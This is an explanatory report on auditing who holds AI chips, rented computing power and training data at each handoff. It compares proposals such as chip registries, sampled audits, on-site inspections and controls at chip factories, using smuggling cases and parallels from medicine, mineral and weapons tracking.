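# Auditing the supply chain of AI training: chips, computing power and data at each handoff

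## The chips, computing power and data, and who hands them to whom

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its output fits a large body of text, images or other data. A training run can use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The company that starts the run seldom makes the chips, often rents them, and gathers only part of the data itself. An audit of the run's supply chain establishes who held the chips, computing power and data at each stage, and whether each went where its holder declared.

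A handoff occurs when one of these resources passes from one holder to another, and an item's chain of custody is the record of who held it at each moment from manufacture to use. Auditors mostly look for diversion, which is the sending of a resource to a user, place or purpose other than the declared one. Leakage is a broader term that also covers theft, unrecorded resale, copying and remote use, whether or not anyone made a false declaration.

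There is more public evidence about how chips change hands than about computing power or data. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the prosecutions that followed revealed in some detail how chips changed hands. Much less is public about rented computing power. Disputes over training data become public mainly through copyright lawsuits, which seldom trace a file from one holder to the next.

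### From the chip designer to the data centre

The relevant chips are accelerators, which carry out many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia is the leading designer, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also names AMD and Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google. These companies are "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay other companies to make them.

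Very few companies make AI chips and the components and machines needed to produce them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and also dominates packaging, the step that joins each logic chip to its memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Stages like these are choke points because nearly all supply must pass through them and few firms control them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an inspector would have to watch fewer than twenty factories.

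The supply chain begins to spread out at server assembly. Nvidia sells its GPUs to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which combine them with thousands of cheaper parts, including networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* calls this stage much harder to trace than the earlier ones because of the number of components, though assembly is known to take place in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico.

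AI chips spread across more companies as they are sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes to the final customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from a server builder, and others from a reseller supplied by a distributor. There are only a few big distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics), and they rarely sell to end customers. The resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world. An auditor could watch the whole output of AI chips at a handful of packaging plants, but a few months later would have to deal with many trading companies, some perhaps founded only the year before.

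The chips then pass to a freight forwarder, which arranges transport and customs papers. The forwarder has possession of the chips but does not own them, and it may know little about the buyer. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a case from August 2025, when federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping export-controlled Nvidia GPUs to China through forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. Investigators had to reconstruct the route afterwards from shipping and payment records.

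Chips can also be billed to one country and shipped to another. In February 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), a Singaporean minister told parliament that Nvidia products delivered to Singapore made up less than one per cent of the company's revenue. The rest of what Nvidia billed to businesses in Singapore never entered the country. This is not improper, since a regional head office often pays for equipment that it installs elsewhere. But an auditor who reads only sales ledgers will record many chips in the wrong country.

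Chips can also be moved again after they reach a data centre. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that smugglers had chips installed and inspected in data centres abroad, then took them apart and shipped them to China for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

### From the data centre to whoever uses the computing power

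Once the chips are running, a second chain starts, in which firms pass on temporary permission to use them. One firm may own the building and another the servers inside it. A cloud firm rents capacity on those servers to a tenant, which may run its own jobs or pass some of its access on to a sub-tenant unknown to the cloud firm. Regulators have had to account for this division of roles. A US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, allowed for different parties owning the data centre, guarding it, owning the chips, controlling the logins and using the computing power (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025).

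Remote access means using chips in another company's data centre without taking delivery of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the export controls, used to advise that this fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale quotes that advice in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So for several years, a company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips, though it allows that some of those chips were probably shipped on to China.

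### From the source of the data to the training run

Data takes a longer and less orderly path. A collector copies web pages, scans books or exports records from a business. The best-known example is Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free copies of billions of web pages. A licensor, such as a publisher or photo archive, owns material or holds rights in it and sells permission to train on it. Labellers tag images, write example answers or rank a model's replies, often as freelancers for a subcontractor. Cleaners remove duplicates, spam and private details. Finally, the training team decides how much of each source to use and trains the model on the mixture.

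The order varies. A file may be cleaned, labelled and then cleaned again, and some "sources" are AI models whose output a developer collects as training material. Nearly every step changes the file, so the text that reaches the training run may not be byte-for-byte identical to anything the original owner held.

The table sets out the main handoffs, with the records that an auditor could ask for at each.

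| Handoff | What passes | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Designer to chip factory | Design files and an order | Wafer orders, production lots |
| Chip factory to packaging plant | Logic chips | Lot numbers, counts of good and failed chips |
| Packaging plant to server builder, by way of the designer | Finished GPUs | Serial numbers, delivery notes |
| Server builder to distributor or reseller | Ownership of servers | Purchase order, invoice, statement of end user |
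| Seller to freight forwarder | Possession only | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data |
| Freight forwarder to data centre | Servers | Receiving report, inventory log |
| Cloud firm to tenant | Access for a time | Allocation logs, bills, usage figures |
| Tenant to sub-tenant | Some of that access | The tenant's own contracts and account logs |
| Collector or licensor to developer | A copy, with or without permission | Collection logs, licence |
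| Labeller or cleaner to training team | An altered copy | Work orders, processing code, file fingerprints |

### Why the three need different audits

Because a chip can only be in one place at a time, diverting chips leaves a shortfall where they should be. If a data centre took delivery of 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 9,000, the other 1,000 are somewhere else and must be accounted for. In principle, checking serial numbers on site is enough to find the shortfall, but in practice the inspector also needs purchase orders and waybills to know how many chips should be there.

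Computing power can change hands without any chips going missing. All 10,000 chips can be in their racks, with the right serial numbers, while a user in another country trains a forbidden model on them. A site visit does not show who is logged in. But two customers cannot both use the same chip at full speed during the same hour, so an auditor can check whether the hours sold and the hours idle add up to the hours the hardware could deliver. A cloud firm that bills for much less computing than its electricity use implies should have to explain the difference.

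An auditor can't track data by counting it, because a thief who copies a dataset leaves the original untouched, and a licensor that sells the same archive to ten developers still has it. The auditor has to compare contents, look for traces of known files in the training set, and read the permissions. Auditors usually worry about chips going out, but with data they worry at least as often about what has come in, such as pirated books, private medical records, or text that someone planted to make the model misbehave.

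Avellar and Grunewald sort checks on exported chips by whether they establish where the chip is, who has acquired it or its computing power, or what that power is being used for. Someone could check all three in person for a crate of servers. When computing power is rented by the hour, the chip's location reveals little about the user. Asking where a copied file is hardly makes sense, since it may be in many places.

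### Who wants an audit, and for what

Among the purposes of these audits, export control has the most practice behind it. A government wants to know whether chips, or the use of them, have reached a country, company or activity that it has ruled out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the US controls assume the ability to verify the user and the use after a sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted parties from getting the same computing power through the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities, and audits are one way to fill that gap.

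Parties to an international agreement to limit AI development would have to account for chips everywhere, including those at home, whereas an export regime needs to follow only the chips it licenses. The government under inspection might also be the one hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, steering every new chip into a monitored facility, and finding the chips that already exist outside. Finding existing chips looks hardest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's computing capacity, could match 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The prospects are better for new chips, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring production from memory production and logic-chip fabrication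 through packaging, testing and server assembly.

A defence ministry or hospital that pays for a model, or for computing power to train its own, wants assurance that it is getting what the contract describes: genuine chips that nobody has tampered with, data that the supplier had a right to use, and a training run that used only that data. Unlike a smuggler, the supplier has a reason to open its records to the buyer, because it wants the sale. The buyer can also pull out of the deal without first having to prove anything in court.

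### Measuring chips of different strengths

A count of chips misleads when the chips differ, so regulators and researchers convert them to common units. The US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip works on. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, lists the server version of Nvidia's H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

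1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The H100 also comes as a plug-in card, which Spheron lists at 1,513 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 12,104. An inventory that records only "H100", without the version, can therefore be off by almost a quarter. Specification sheets also give a speed twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in a regular pattern. The export rules use the lower, "dense" figure.

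Researchers more often express capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its speed, in dense 8-bit operations per second, by the H100's. On that scale, 400 of the older A100 chips come to 126 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts about 80,000 chips in one alleged smuggling scheme, half of them Nvidia's newer and faster B200, into roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents. Both units leave out memory. The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same processor as the H100, although it has much more memory (141 gigabytes against 80), which helps with many jobs.

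TPP and H100-equivalents measure capacity, meaning how fast the hardware could work. The amount of work actually done is a different quantity, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% of peak 8-bit speed performs about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds × 10,000 chips). Half as many chips would do the same work in 60 days, so a limit on capacity and a limit on total work can apply to different people.

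### An order of 10,000 chips for Malaysia

Suppose a server builder sells 1,250 servers, each with eight H100s, to a reseller. The reseller sells them to a company with a data centre in Malaysia, and a freight forwarder carries them there. The data-centre company rents the capacity to tenants. If everyone is honest, 1,250 servers appear on the builder's invoice, on the forwarder's waybill and in the receiving log, and the serial numbers of all 10,000 H100s match at each handoff.

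The order is invented, but its size is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that a case against Aperia, a group of Singaporean companies, involves about 10,000 H100s. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, Singaporean prosecutors allege that Aperia executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers the group bought between November 2023 and February 2025. AsiaOne reports that two other companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. No court has yet ruled on the charges. Restricted chips are also diverted in far smaller shipments. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000 each, which is probably not much more than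 the price of one eight-GPU server.

Prices suggest how tempting it would be to smuggle the chips in the example. Epoch AI values the 10,000 Aperia chips at about $250 million at manufacturers' prices, or $25,000 each. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* reports that a Chinese appliance maker ordered 300 eight-GPU H100 servers through a broker in Malaysia for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, a dishonest reseller would get $500 million for the Aperia chips, before the costs of smuggling, compared with $250 million for an honest reseller charging manufacturers' prices.

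The whole order comes to 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 158 million TPP, and draws roughly 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that satellites might no longer reliably pick out data centres below about that size. The order is also well above the threshold at which a US rule of November 2026 begins to require a licence for giving Chinese companies remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains this threshold, which is 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. The Malaysian company would cross it by renting 95 of its 1,250 servers to a Chinese tenant, without moving any chips.

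## Whether to trace every transfer or check only the end point

An auditor could trace the 1,250 servers in the Malaysian order through the invoices, waybill and receiving log, or fly to the data centre and count them. Counting is quicker and shows whether the chips are there, which is what an export regulator most wants to know. Tracing the servers through the records depends on companies that may not want to help, but it can show who had the chips when they went missing.

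A spreadsheet could hold a record of every transfer. The order changes hands three times (builder to reseller, reseller to forwarder, forwarder to data centre), which makes 3,750 entries for the servers, or 30,000 for the individual chips. The difficulty is that the entries come from several companies, probably in several countries, and a company with something to hide writes its own entries.

Most published proposals combine some tracing with some counting. They disagree about which should carry the weight.

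### Recording every transfer

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, a "pause button" for AI in the form of a worldwide regime that could stop any training run above a set amount of computing. Checking only declared data centres would miss a training run in an undeclared one, so the paper proposes giving every high-performance chip a cryptographic identifier at manufacture. A central database would log each chip's owner, location and declared purpose, and every later transfer between organisations or across borders.

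Customs officers would compare shipments with this database and seize undeclared chips. Outside auditors would visit large data centres and read the usage logs. Software would search for contradictions, such as a chip reporting activity from outside the region of the laboratory that registered it. A full record is useful because an honest transfer appears in the records of both the seller and the buyer, so a reseller hiding a sale must leave a gap or find a buyer who will also lie.

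Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the job is hard. Factories turn out millions of these chips a year, the chips are easy to carry, and most of them do ordinary commercial work, so the system would have to run largely by itself. They also warn that a custody system without routine, credible checks could become symbolic.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a similar rule out of a different concern, that terrorists or small hostile states could acquire dangerous AI. Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, whose handlers track each shipment and measure the quantity before and after transit. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. A company with a good record might earn an exemption, provided it reported every resale or relocation to the authorities.

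They argue that the change could come quickly and without holding up legitimate trade, because BIS already licenses exports. Enforcement officers would check the paperwork by visiting data centres and comparing the chips there with the declared inventory. Chips written off as broken or obsolete would go through verified decommissioning, so owners couldn't easily sell chips and report them as scrapped.

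### Recording transfers but auditing only a sample

Keeping a record of transfers but checking only part of it would cost less than checking all of it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a registry. If a chip were diverted, the last company registered as holding it would be accountable. Auditors would check the registry at random and inspect companies anywhere from the chip factory to the data centre. Convergence Analysis, a research group, has evaluated a US version that would require high-end chips to be registered and their transfers reported.

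The rule about the latest holder makes diversion harder to hide. Suppose the reseller in the Malaysian example sells 100 servers to a smuggler. If it doesn't report the sale, the registry still lists the servers under its name, and an auditor can ask to see them. To pass on the responsibility, the reseller must name a buyer, and an honest company won't sign for servers it never received. Belfield expects the rule to give every company in the chain a strong incentive to detect and discourage diversion.

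He argues for sampling because regulators fear frontier training runs, those at the leading edge of the field, and supplying one illegally would mean diverting so many chips that random audits would probably find some of them. That seems right for a scheme on the scale of the Aperia allegations. It is less convincing for the shipments that C4ADS found, which averaged little more than one server each, unless they all ended up in the same place.

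Belfield also thinks a registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He and his co-authors on an earlier paper estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips, so the registry would not affect most of the industry. But none of the six is a reseller, so the registry would cover what the largest cloud companies buy for themselves and miss deals like those in which Aperia allegedly posed as an end user and resold servers.

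### Going straight to the data centre

Avellar and Grunewald ask what the United States could do within about a year under its existing export rules. Within those limits, they consider it infeasible to follow every chip's full paper trail, because there are too many intermediaries in too many jurisdictions. They would still trace a random sample of chips through the documents, mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. They expect this sampling alone to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, since companies can forge documents and hide their ownership.

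Avellar and Grunewald rate such document checks low for effectiveness. They rate three other methods high: on-site inspections, short-notice demands that an owner send in a particular chip, and measurements of how quickly a chip replies to servers at known locations. All three test the chip itself, so a company that no longer has its chips can't pass by showing convincing invoices. Avellar and Grunewald would screen continuously with the timing measurements and reserve inspections for risky exports and for sites where something looks wrong.

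The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say that even this would not fully make up for the agency's lack of resources. This is one reason they favour checks that private companies can carry out alongside BIS. They consider a check useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if smugglers can still get around it.

This position still requires some records. To pick chips at random for return, BIS would need a central register of serial numbers and owners, which Avellar and Grunewald recommend. They think it would also help officials spot reports that contradict each other. They disagree with Al Ramiah and colleagues mostly about how far such a register could extend beyond US companies.

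### Controlling the few places where chips are made

Koopmanschap and Barten would take advantage of the narrowest part of the supply chain by having inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. (Koopmanschap also worked on the "pause button" paper.) By default, governments would block any transfer out of the monitored system. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, governments would halt production there. They would also block exports of chip-making equipment by default, to stop anyone building a factory outside the system.

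This proposal also involves tracing, but over a much shorter and simpler route. Chips could lawfully go only from one monitored place to another, so auditors would not have to trace them through an open resale market. If tracking failed anyway, the parties could realistically threaten to stop making new chips, because only a handful of plants produce them. Belfield compares this small number of producers with the nuclear trade, where each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

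*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives another reason to start at the factory: a hidden data centre can be very hard to find later. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and AI accounts for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use. Training one model across distant sites is also getting easier. Twenty sites of that size could share a run that needs 100,000 H100s. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it.

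Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether their scheme is technically possible, and they acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may hinder it sooner than technical ones. Checks at the factory gate also can't cover chips that have already left. Owners would have to declare those chips, and inspectors would have to find any that went undeclared.

### Getting records from abroad

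An American exporter must file the details of a shipment electronically before the goods leave, and BIS can read those filings. It is much harder to see what happens to the chips once a foreign company owns them. Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracking them after that point may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because an auditor would need the foreign company's records and might have to inspect its premises. The register they recommend could likewise cover re-exports only as far as foreign governments and re-exporters were willing to cooperate.

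Supporters of fuller records respond to this by proposing to make cooperation a condition of doing business. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest denying companies that do not comply access to firmware updates, design software and cloud services. Hendrycks and colleagues would ban future shipments to offenders. Belfield adds that AI chips are hard to stockpile because each generation falls behind within a few years or even months, so a company that wants to compete has to keep buying.

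The threat should work well on an established cloud company. It is much weaker against a trading firm set up last year that never intended to place a second order. Many of the chips that auditors worry about pass through firms roughly like this.

### Who answers for a chip after resale

Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under current US law, Nvidia or a server builder is responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells its chips on only if the company had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. The term is broad, so a seller must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and it may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the chips for. Foreign resellers are liable too, since in the government's phrase "the law follows the goods". The United States can fine them on its own authority,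 but to try them it must obtain an indictment and extradite someone.

Belfield's rule would largely avoid disputes about who knew what. An investigator would have to establish only that a chip had gone astray and which company the registry last listed as its holder. This is simpler, but an honest company can be held responsible for chips stolen from its warehouse. If the last recorded holder is a shell company with no assets or staff, holding it responsible achieves little. The rule works best if sellers have reason to fear that a buyer will disappear, but under a strict reading a seller is safe as soon as the registry records the transfer.

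The current "knowledge" standard could usefully supplement the custody rule. A seller that recorded a sale to an obvious shell company would have followed the custody rule but could still be liable for ignoring the warning signs.

### What an inspector has to know before counting

Avellar and Grunewald accept that inspections work best alongside reliable export documents, since inspectors need a figure to compare their count with. They make an exception for gross discrepancies. If BIS has only a vague idea that a very large number of chips went to a site, and the building is too small to hold them, BIS has enough reason to investigate.

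Licence applications and export filings already give BIS quantities and end users, but they record shipments over time rather than what is on site now. Suppose the Malaysian company received 10,000 chips, lawfully sold 2,000 to a neighbour and scrapped 45 that had failed. The filings would show 10,000 chips, but an inspector would count 7,955. Without the resale and disposal records, the inspector could not distinguish this company from one that had smuggled 2,045 chips. US record-keeping rules do not generally require inventory logs, although BIS does require them, with reports twice a year, from data centres in its scheme for pre-approved foreign buyers.

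The company's own inventory is a poor substitute if the company can write it on the morning of the visit, because it would leave out the chips it had sold. The comparison with "declared inventories" that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind is stronger because sellers would already have identified the chips in a licence application. An end-point check therefore needs at least two reliable records, one of what arrived and one of anything that has lawfully left, which is still far less than a history of every handoff.

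Inspectors who visit only the sites on a declared list cannot find an undeclared one. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, once relied heavily on routine visits to facilities, and that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

### Whether it matters where the chips went missing

If 1,000 H100s go missing, the parties to a pause agreement most urgently need to know that they are gone, since the chips are equally dangerous whether the reseller kept them or the data centre sold them. But a prosecutor can't charge anyone based on a shortfall alone. A licensing officer also needs to know where the chips went missing, because the next shipment may involve the same forwarder and a different data centre, or the other way round. An end-point check leaves every company on the route under suspicion.

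Belfield's rule avoids this problem by assigning responsibility without first reconstructing the theft. That may be enough to impose a fine, but it gives investigators less help in finding the chips. If the chips were stolen from a warehouse that never appeared in the register, the next shipment may disappear from the same place.

Tracing every transfer can also expose a diversion sooner. If the data centre has to confirm delivery, a missing confirmation can raise the alarm within days, whereas a physical inspection might take place a year later. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing a chip's replies has a similar limitation, since it works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. It can't detect a smuggler taking chips from a warehouse before then.

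### What medicines, minerals and weapons have to teach

Regulators of other goods have already had to choose between tracing every transfer and checking only the end point. The United States chose tracing for medicines. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) requires manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and dispensers to exchange information about a drug every time its ownership changes, so that investigators can quickly find a dangerous drug and remove it from circulation.

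The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has tested how well companies do this. For its report *Drug Supply Chain Security*, it interviewed 40 dispensers, such as retail and hospital pharmacies, between December 2016 and February 2017. Only 26 had received everything the Act required. The other 14 lacked a few elements, and two of the 40 did not know the Act existed.

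The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Ownership—But Not Physical Movement—of Selected Drugs Can Be Traced* (2020) describes a later, harder test, in which inspectors tried to trace 44 drugs through the whole chain. They traced 37 back to the manufacturer, according to Brennan's *OIG Finds Most Drugs can be Traced Through Supply Chain* (2020). For the other seven, the documents between wholesaler and manufacturer were typically missing or did not match. One wholesaler refused to hand over its documents.

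The inspectors had less success tracing the drugs' physical movement. The HHS Office of Inspector General could not trace it for 21 of the 44 drugs, because the records did not identify the places the drugs had shipped from, including the premises of logistics firms that stored or carried them for the owners. The Act does not require companies to record these locations. An auditor of AI chips would have the same problem with freight forwarders. A register of owners could correctly show the Malaysian servers passing from the reseller to the data-centre company and still omit the warehouse where they spent two weeks.

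The figure of 37 out of 44 probably overstates how well tracing would work for chips. The drug companies were trading under one country's law, and a pharmacy doesn't want to buy a fake, whereas the buyer of a smuggled chip often knowingly takes part in the smuggling. The test also worked backwards, from a drug in the legitimate chain to its maker. This is a good way to detect counterfeits that have entered the chain, but it reveals little about genuine goods that have been diverted, because the trace has to start from a product still in the chain. On the other hand, the sample was small, and parts of the Act had not taken effect when the inspectors began their studies.

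The European Union checks prescription medicines mainly at the two ends of the supply chain. The manufacturer prints a unique code on the pack and enters it in a database, and the pharmacy scans the pack before dispensing it, which marks the code as used. Wholesalers check only some packs. If a counterfeiter copies or invents a code, the pharmacist's scan should bring up a warning, even though nobody has traced the pack's route. A similar system for chips would register them at packaging and check them off at installation. If no data centre had checked off a chip after six months, that would need an explanation.

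Medicines and chips differ after that point. A pack of pills has no resale value to the trade once a patient has taken it home, so no later scan is needed. A chip keeps its resale value after installation, and the alleged DeepSeek smugglers only had to wait for the inspection to end before moving the chips.

Audits of conflict minerals, which are metals such as tin and gold from mines that may finance armed groups, concentrate on smelters. Many mines supply each smelter, and once the ore has melted nobody can tell which mine the metal came from, so auditors examine what the smelter bought and from whom. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the US rules on these minerals as a precedent for tracking chip-making equipment and components, since the rules combine documents, outside audits and central registries.

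Smelters and chip-packaging plants are both choke points, but smuggling happens at different stages. Smuggled ore enters the chain before the smelter, so an audit there can still catch it. Smuggled chips leave the chain after packaging, so an audit of the plant gives a reliable count of the chips shipped but doesn't show where they went next. Training data is more like ore. A developer blends many sources into one mixture, and it is much easier for an auditor to check the sources beforehand than to separate them afterward.

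American monitoring of exported weapons comes closest to a pure end-point check. For the more sensitive weapons, US officials visit the sites where foreign forces store them and count them against a list of the serial numbers delivered. The list is good because the US government arranged the transfer, and the officials can enter because the recipient government accepted inspections as part of the deal. A chip inspector may have neither a good list nor a right to enter if the holder is a private company that bought its servers third-hand.

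Chips are easier to account for than missiles in one respect, because they break down at a low and fairly steady rate. An army can say that it fired a missing missile, and during a war that may be impossible to disprove. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year, or 45 in a fleet of 10,000. A company with a fleet that size would need to explain why 500 had failed in a year. But someone can defeat a serial-number check by putting the label on other equipment. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro had serial-number stickers put on dummy servers, which stood in for equipment already on its way to China.

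### Which failures each option would reveal

These comparisons all concern physical objects. For rented computing power, following every transfer means recording each tenant and sub-tenant. Al Ramiah and colleagues count this as part of tracing, and would require large cloud providers to verify their customers' identity and log what they use. Avellar and Grunewald treat audits of the computing capacity a cloud provider allots to its customers as a separate check from inspecting the hardware, and rate these audits medium for effectiveness.

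Copied data doesn't appear in custody records either, unless the person who makes the copy reports it, so an auditor has the best chance of finding it by checking the end point, the training set.

The table assumes that each option works roughly as its supporters intend. A front buyer is a company that claims to be the end user but is buying for someone else.

| Failure | Record of every transfer | Transfer record with random audits | End-point check | Choke-point control |
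|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front buyer | Only if auditors look behind the buyer's name or visit it | If the buyer falls in the sample | Yes, if the chips are not at the declared site | Yes, if only monitored sites may receive chips |
| Theft in transit | Yes, including the stage of the journey, if carriers report as well as owners | The shortfall, if the shipment falls in the sample | The shortfall, if the inspector has a delivery list | Yes, when chips fail to reach the monitored site |
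| Later resale | Yes, if the parties report it; otherwise when the recorded holder cannot produce the chips | If auditors visit the recorded holder after the sale | Only if the check comes after the sale | Yes, as long as monitoring of the site continues |
| Remote use | Only if the record extends to cloud customers | Only if the audits extend to usage logs | No, because the chips are all present | Only if inspectors also monitor what the chips run |
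| Copied data | No, unless the copier reports it | No, unless the copier reports it | Only by comparing the training set with known files | No |

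## Registering chips at manufacture and packaging

Inspectors compare a chip register with a count of the chips. The register is most reliable if it starts at the factory, before anyone can sell a chip without recording the sale. The first entry for each chip, made there, records its identity, holder and location.

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit, called dies, on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. The factory tests the dies and saws the wafer apart, and those that pass go on to packaging and then into boards and servers. Some units fail at every stage, so an auditor has to count them more than once.

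| Stage | What the auditor counts | Identity available | Why fewer reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Wafers started and finished | Lot and wafer number | Breakage, faulty processing |
| Die | Good and failed dies | A number stored in tiny fuses on the die | Failed tests |
| Packaged chip | Chips that pass the final test | A secret key inside the chip | Faulty joints or memory |
| Board | Working boards | Printed serial number | Faults, spares held back |
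| Server | Servers, and the chips in each | Serial number on the case | Returns and repairs |

The final test after packaging is probably the best time to register each chip individually. Before then, a die has no memory attached and may still be scrapped, so counting by the lot is enough. If registration happens much later, the chip will already be with a server builder. Each board and server can then have its own entry, linked to the chips inside it, so that an auditor can tell a routine repair from a missing chip.

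### A printed number and a secret key

Customs officers can read a printed serial number without turning on the hardware. But anyone with a label printer can copy it, as the alleged use of stickers on dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggests. A number stored in a chip's fuses is harder to change, though someone who has read it could program other hardware to report the same number.

A chip can use a secret key to prove its identity without revealing the key. During the final test, the chip generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays inside it and a public key that goes into the register. An inspector can later send the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. A cheat can't reuse a recorded reply because the next random number will be different. This process is called attestation, and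 auditors could also use it to establish a chip's location. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key, mainly so that customers can confirm that their data is on genuine hardware.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting the private key as the main security problem. Anyone who extracts it can make another machine pose as the chip. If the factory writes the key into the chip, instead of having the chip generate its own, a dishonest employee could keep a copy. A chip also can't use its key to prove its identity while it is switched off in a crate, so a register would need both the printed number for goods in transit and the key for chips that someone can switch on.

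Buyers may also distrust a key that serves a foreign government's purposes. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device backed by the US National Security Agency that gave the government access to its keys. Foreign companies responded by advertising alternatives. Unlike Clipper's keys, an identity key doesn't unlock anyone's data, but a supplier would still have to persuade its customers of that. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation.

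### Why the factories are a good place to count

Packaging is perhaps the narrowest of the few choke points that nearly all AI chips must pass through. Koopmanschap and Barten find no current alternative of comparable scale or yield to TSMC's CoWoS process, which mounts logic and memory side by side on a slice of silicon. They also think nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would have to be too large and complex. If useful AI eventually needs much less computing, simpler factories might suffice, and those would be easier to hide.

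A register opened at TSMC would still miss chips from China's own factories. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes AI chips for Huawei. This gap matters little for export controls, but a worldwide agreement would also need SMIC's figures.

A chip registry would need some way to check TSMC's chip count, because without factory inspections the registry starts from whatever number TSMC reports. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections at chip factories.

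### Using memory to check the number of chips

Memory makers' records offer a check that doesn't depend on the chip factory. An H100's high-bandwidth memory comes in five stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Suppose the three memory makers report delivering 52,000 of these stacks for H100 production:

52,000 stacks ÷ 5 stacks per chip = 10,400 chips

If the register lists only 9,000 new H100s, 7,000 memory stacks are left over, enough for another 1,400 chips. Those chips may not exist, because the packaging plant could have 4,000 of the stacks in its storeroom and have ruined the other 3,000. An auditor can check this by counting the stacks in the storeroom and asking to see the ruined ones.

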